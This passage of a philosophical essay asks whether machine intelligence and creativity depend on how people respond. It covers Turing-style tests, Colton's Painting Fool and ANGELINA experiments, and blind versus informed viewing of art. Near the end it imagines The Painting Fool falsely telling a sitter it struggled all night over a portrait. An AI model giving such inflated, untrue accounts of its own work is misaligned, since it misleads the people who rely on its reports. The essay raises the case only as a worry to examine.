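On that model, an interrogator who is fooled by a machine provisionally counts it as intelligent, presuming it has whatever inner organisation intelligent things share. We withdraw the verdict if it turns out not to. This is sensible, but it gives the public very little power, because the interrogator's response only affects which machines we investigate. Whether a machine is intelligent then depends on facts about the machine. In practice, this is close to Moor's view that a pass is evidence which later discoveries can outweigh,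 though Wheeler thinks his own account better reflects the interrogator's central place in the game. The model also requires that brains and intelligent machines share some organisation, and nobody has yet identified one in the way chemists identified water as H2O.

So people's responses can make a machine intelligent only on the transparency model.

### Creativity by declaration

*On Acid Drops and Teardrops* (Colton, Cook and colleagues, 2014) makes a similar claim about creativity, that nobody is creative independently of context and interpretation. It compares creativity to what the philosopher John Locke called a secondary quality. A secondary quality, such as colour, depends on perception, while a primary quality, such as mass, belongs to the object however anyone perceives it. Pease and Colton, who wrote the paper with two colleagues, had attacked Turing-style tests for art three years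 earlier.

Colton and his co-authors add that creativity is an *essentially contested concept*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for a concept whose proper use people will always dispute. Two people who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils can have a laboratory test it, because they agree on what "oils" means, but if they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they probably also disagree about what art is. Colton and his co-authors regard such disputes over creativity as healthy, because they help a society to change.

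They argue that, because there is no consensus, an authority can sometimes make a person creative by saying so. They compare this to "I pronounce you husband and wife", which changes the facts instead of reporting them. When Nicholas Serota, then the long-serving director of the Tate galleries, called a piece a great work of art, it became one, at least temporarily. A respected critic can likewise make software uncreative by declaring that it cannot be creative.

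The comparison with a wedding is weaker than it looks. The law gives a registrar the power to marry people, whatever the guests think. The institutional theory of art at least tries to say who holds such a power over art, but no one has given Serota the power to make people creative. Colton and colleagues explain his influence by treating "X is creative" as shorthand for "most people agree that they perceive X as creative". But then Serota's statement is a claim about public opinion that a survey could refute, and he can make it come true only by persuading people, as an advertiser can. This reading also settles who is creative by opinion poll, which Turing thought an absurd way to find out whether machines think. Colton, Pease and colleagues write in a later chapter, *Stakeholder Groups in Computational Creativity Research and Practice*, that the sentence is "often" shorthand for this. That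 is more plausible, but it leaves open what the sentence means the rest of the time.

### The humanity gap

When people know nothing about a human artist, they tend to imagine a background, such as a painter in a Parisian garret who sells pictures for meals, and they assume by default that the artist is creative. Most people know too little about programs to imagine anything comparable about software. Colton and colleagues call this difference the *humanity gap*. They think Turing-style comparisons make it worse, because these tests remove any commentary the software might have produced about its work, and because people who then learn where the work came from notice how much they wanted a person behind it.

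This argument does not describe the blind stage of a test very well. Viewers who do not know which pictures a machine made can imagine a painter for those too, and most of Alexander's readers who preferred an AI picture believed that a person had made it. The argument better describes what happens once viewers are told, because they learn that the painter they imagined does not exist and have nothing to put in his place. Colton and colleagues did not test whether blind comparisons make people more hostile to software in the long run.

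They propose two remedies. The first is for software to explain what it does. It would start by giving its works titles, then write commentaries on them, tell stories about how it made them, and finally discuss them with people. Colton's program The Painting Fool did some of this at an exhibition in Paris in 2013, where it painted portraits of about a hundred visitors. All day it read *Guardian* articles, scored each as positive or negative, and averaged the last ten scores to set one of six "moods". The mood guided its choice of style, and sitters usually took home a portrait with a commentary explaining it. In its worst moods, about one attempt in six, the program refused to paint, quoted something depressing it had read, and sent the sitter away. It added that it had not used random numbers to make this decision. Colton and colleagues had noticed that people enjoy a program's surprises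 until they learn that a random number generator produced them.

The other remedy is to treat machine art as a different kind of thing from human art. A teardrop and a drop of acid look alike but affect people very differently. They argue that a poem by a program likewise differs from a poem by a person, even if every letter is the same, because readers will respond to it differently. They suggest a separate name, such as "a-poem", so that readers know not to expect a human connection. This would avoid some disappointment, as separate categories for AI pictures do in competitions. But it would also make it harder to show that machines are creative, because people could admire a-poems enormously by a separate standard without accepting that the program is creative in the way poets are.

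In December 2013 the same researchers entered two games by their program ANGELINA in Ludum Dare, a contest in which people make a video game in a few days and then rate one another's. They presented one game as the work of software, with a commentary by the program. For the other they removed every reference to software. These were the places out of 780 entries, so a lower number is better:

| Category | *To That Sect* (software named as the designer) | *Stretch Bouquet Point* (software not mentioned) |
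|---|---|---|
| Overall | 500 | 551 |
| Mood | 180 | 479 |
| Audio | 211 | 444 |
| Innovation | 282 | 525 |
| Humour | 403 | 318 |

The label appeared to help, contrary to what most label experiments find, but these were two different games and one may simply have been better. Seventy people rated the first and only 26 the second, and ANGELINA's followers had promoted the first. The innovation score is the most interesting, because the researchers themselves saw nothing very innovative in *To That Sect*. One reviewer gave it points for innovation because a program had designed it. It seems more natural to say that the reviewers were praising the people who wrote ANGELINA than that the game was moderately innovative because observers said so.

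### Blind or informed?

A response-dependent account has no content unless it specifies whose response counts and in what conditions. It also can't define suitable conditions as those in which people get the answer right. Wheeler explains that the philosopher Crispin Wright calls such definitions "whatever-it-takes" formulations because they are true of anything. For example, people correctly judge what is poisonous in whatever conditions lead them to judge it correctly.

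Choosing suitable viewing conditions is fairly easy for colour, because most people see alike in daylight and can distinguish more shades in it than under a street lamp. For machine art, the two obvious candidates are blind and informed viewing, and they can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a hundred visitors look at Ines's ferry picture before the librarian puts up her card, and eighty say that whoever made it is creative. The librarian then puts up the card and asks the same hundred whether the generator is creative, and only fifteen say yes, although the picture is the same. The generator is therefore creative if blind viewing is the suitable condition, but not if informed viewing is. Calling it "creative-when-blind and not creative-when-informed" would only restate the survey results.

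The argument for the blind condition is that it excludes irrelevant considerations. Turing hid his machine so that judges would not penalise it for its appearance. Some of the label experiments suggest that people who know a machine made a work may reject it however good it is. If their verdict were decisive, they could make machine creativity impossible just by being stubborn. Knowing how a machine works may also make people unfairly dismiss its work. Arielli and Manovich suggest in *AI-aesthetics and the Anthropocentric Myth of Creativity* that people call processes "creative" when they don't understand them. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, commentators called its thirty-seventh move in the second game unusually creative, although the program had chosen it by the same kind of evaluation as every other move. If understanding a process is enough to make it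 seem uncreative, observers who fully understood human thought would have to stop calling people creative too.

The case for the informed condition is that creativity, unlike colour, depends on how a thing was made. A red tomato is red whatever its history, but a viewer can't see from a picture whether its maker invented the composition or copied it. In the blind condition, a photocopier given a good original would count as creative. Arielli and Manovich argue, in discussing Noll's imitation of Mondrian, that we admire Mondrian's paintings as the result of a long artistic development that the program did not go through, and that without this history the paintings would be interesting patterns with no artistic value.

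The eighty visitors who were not told that a generator made the work may not have been responding to the generator at all, since most of them probably had some local painter in mind. If they credited the work to a painter, their admiration for it should not be counted as a favourable response to the generator.

The informed side seems to have the stronger case, but the librarian's card informs visitors poorly. They learn from it that the maker is a machine, which invites prejudice, but little about how the machine works, which they need to know. An experimenter could try to separate the two by describing how the picture was made without saying whether the maker was a person. She might tell visitors that the maker had studied many pictures of harbours, received a one-line request, and produced two hundred versions without looking back at any of them, and that someone else chose this one. Visitors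 might guess that the maker was a machine, since few painters work like that, but they would at least be judging the process.

Suitable observers are just as hard to specify. Turing wanted people who were not experts on machines, but judging art normally calls for people who know about art. Such people often disagree with everyone else, as Davis did with Porter and Machery's readers about ChatGPT's poems. There is also no neutral party to appeal to. The later chapter by Colton and colleagues lists groups with a stake in the answer, including artists who fear for their jobs and AI researchers whose livelihoods depend on the idea that machines can be intelligent.

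The reasons for preferring one condition to another all raise a problem for the theory. We want observers to know about copying because copying matters to creativity, and it would matter even if no observer ever found out. This suggests that a maker is creative partly because of a fact about the process, which good observers detect but do not create.

### Can a whole public be wrong?

In 1773 Phillis Wheatley, a young woman enslaved in Boston, published a book of poems in London. Many white readers did not believe that an African could have written them, so the book included a statement in which eighteen prominent Bostonians, including the governor, vouched for her. Wheatley could already write poetry before they did so, so any theory on which their recognition made her creative must be wrong.

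A good reply for defenders of response-dependence is that prejudiced people are not suitable observers. *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* argues that a judgement can be objective if it is free from personal bias, even if it does not describe something independent of all human responses. Proudfoot's formula also treats appearing intelligent in the game only as sufficient for being intelligent, so someone whom the public refuses to recognise may still be intelligent.

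The reply does not help everyone. Proudfoot contrasts her reading of Turing with that of the philosopher Shlomo Danziger, who thinks that for Turing a machine is intelligent if society sees it as intelligent. By that standard, Wheatley's doubters could not have been wrong while they were in the majority. Colton and colleagues are in a similar position, because they allow an authority to take creativity away. They could say that the doubters' verdict held only until a better one replaced it. But they would then have to explain why the new verdict is better, and the obvious explanation is that Wheatley really had written good poems.

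Natale and Henrickson ask when people perceive a computer as creative, without settling whether it is. In a popular article from the same year, however, Henrickson and Natale (2022) state that "no computer is objectively creative" and that beauty is in the eye of the beholder. This view does not follow from the fact that settings and publicity affect what people think. Lighting affects what colour people think a scarf is, but they can still check its colour in daylight.

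### Intelligence by mistake

The opposite worry is that deceiving the public would be enough to make a machine intelligent. Moor's machine with a hidden person at the controls would appear intelligent to an average interrogator in the actual world, so it seems to qualify as intelligent under Proudfoot's formula.

She argues that deception is harder than critics suppose. In early contests based on Turing's test, interrogators were extremely suspicious and would rather mistake a person for a machine than be embarrassed by the opposite error. The machine also competes against a human, so any tendency to see minds everywhere should help both contestants equally. But these points show only that false passes would be rare, and don't explain what would make a pass false.

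A more direct answer is that the hidden person was the one who appeared intelligent. The interrogator was right to sense intelligence but attributed it to the wrong object, like someone who praises a ventriloquist's dummy for its wit. This seems right, and it also applies to the photocopier, since the creativity that visitors sense in a copy belongs to whoever made the original. But to give this answer, one has to trace where the words or the picture came from, which requires examining more than the response itself. This is no difficulty for Wheeler's model, in which the machine was always fool's gold, something that appeared intelligent but was not.

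The worry is more pressing for creativity, because Colton and colleagues say that software's accounts of its work may include fictions. Suppose The Painting Fool told a sitter that it had struggled all night over her portrait, when it had taken five minutes. If she then thought the program more creative, and her response counted towards its creativity, a false claim would have made it more creative. A novelist who invents a romantic past for himself may sell more books, but we do not normally think the invention makes him more imaginative.

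### Creativity without intelligence

Creativity may be partly response-dependent even if intelligence is not. One way to check is to ask whether the quality explains people's response or the response explains the quality. Imagine a castaway who works out how to build a raft. A response-dependent account can still count her as intelligent without an audience, because she would appear intelligent to anyone who came by, just as a tomato in a dark cupboard is still red if it would look red in daylight. But the raft floats because she solved the problem, and a visitor would be impressed for the same reason, so her intelligence explains the response. A joke, by contrast, is funny because people with a normal sense of humour would laugh at it, and it would not be funny if none of them ever could.

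Creativity seems to depend partly on recognition and partly on facts that recognition can't change. A creative work has to be new, and whether Ines's generator produced a new picture or reproduced an old one doesn't depend on how people respond to it. The work must also be interesting, moving or valuable in some other way, and it is hard to see what could make a picture moving other than its power to move people.

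Turing's reply to Lovelace has the same two parts, since it asked for a result that was both interesting and unanticipated. Proudfoot takes this as another response-dependent criterion, in which a machine originates what it does if it appears to do so to the people educating it. Turing compared their reaction to the pleasure of a teacher whose pupil does something she never taught him. The criterion is plausible as an account of what makes the result interesting, but less plausible as an account of where the idea came from, because the teacher would be just as delighted if the pupil had got it from his sister.
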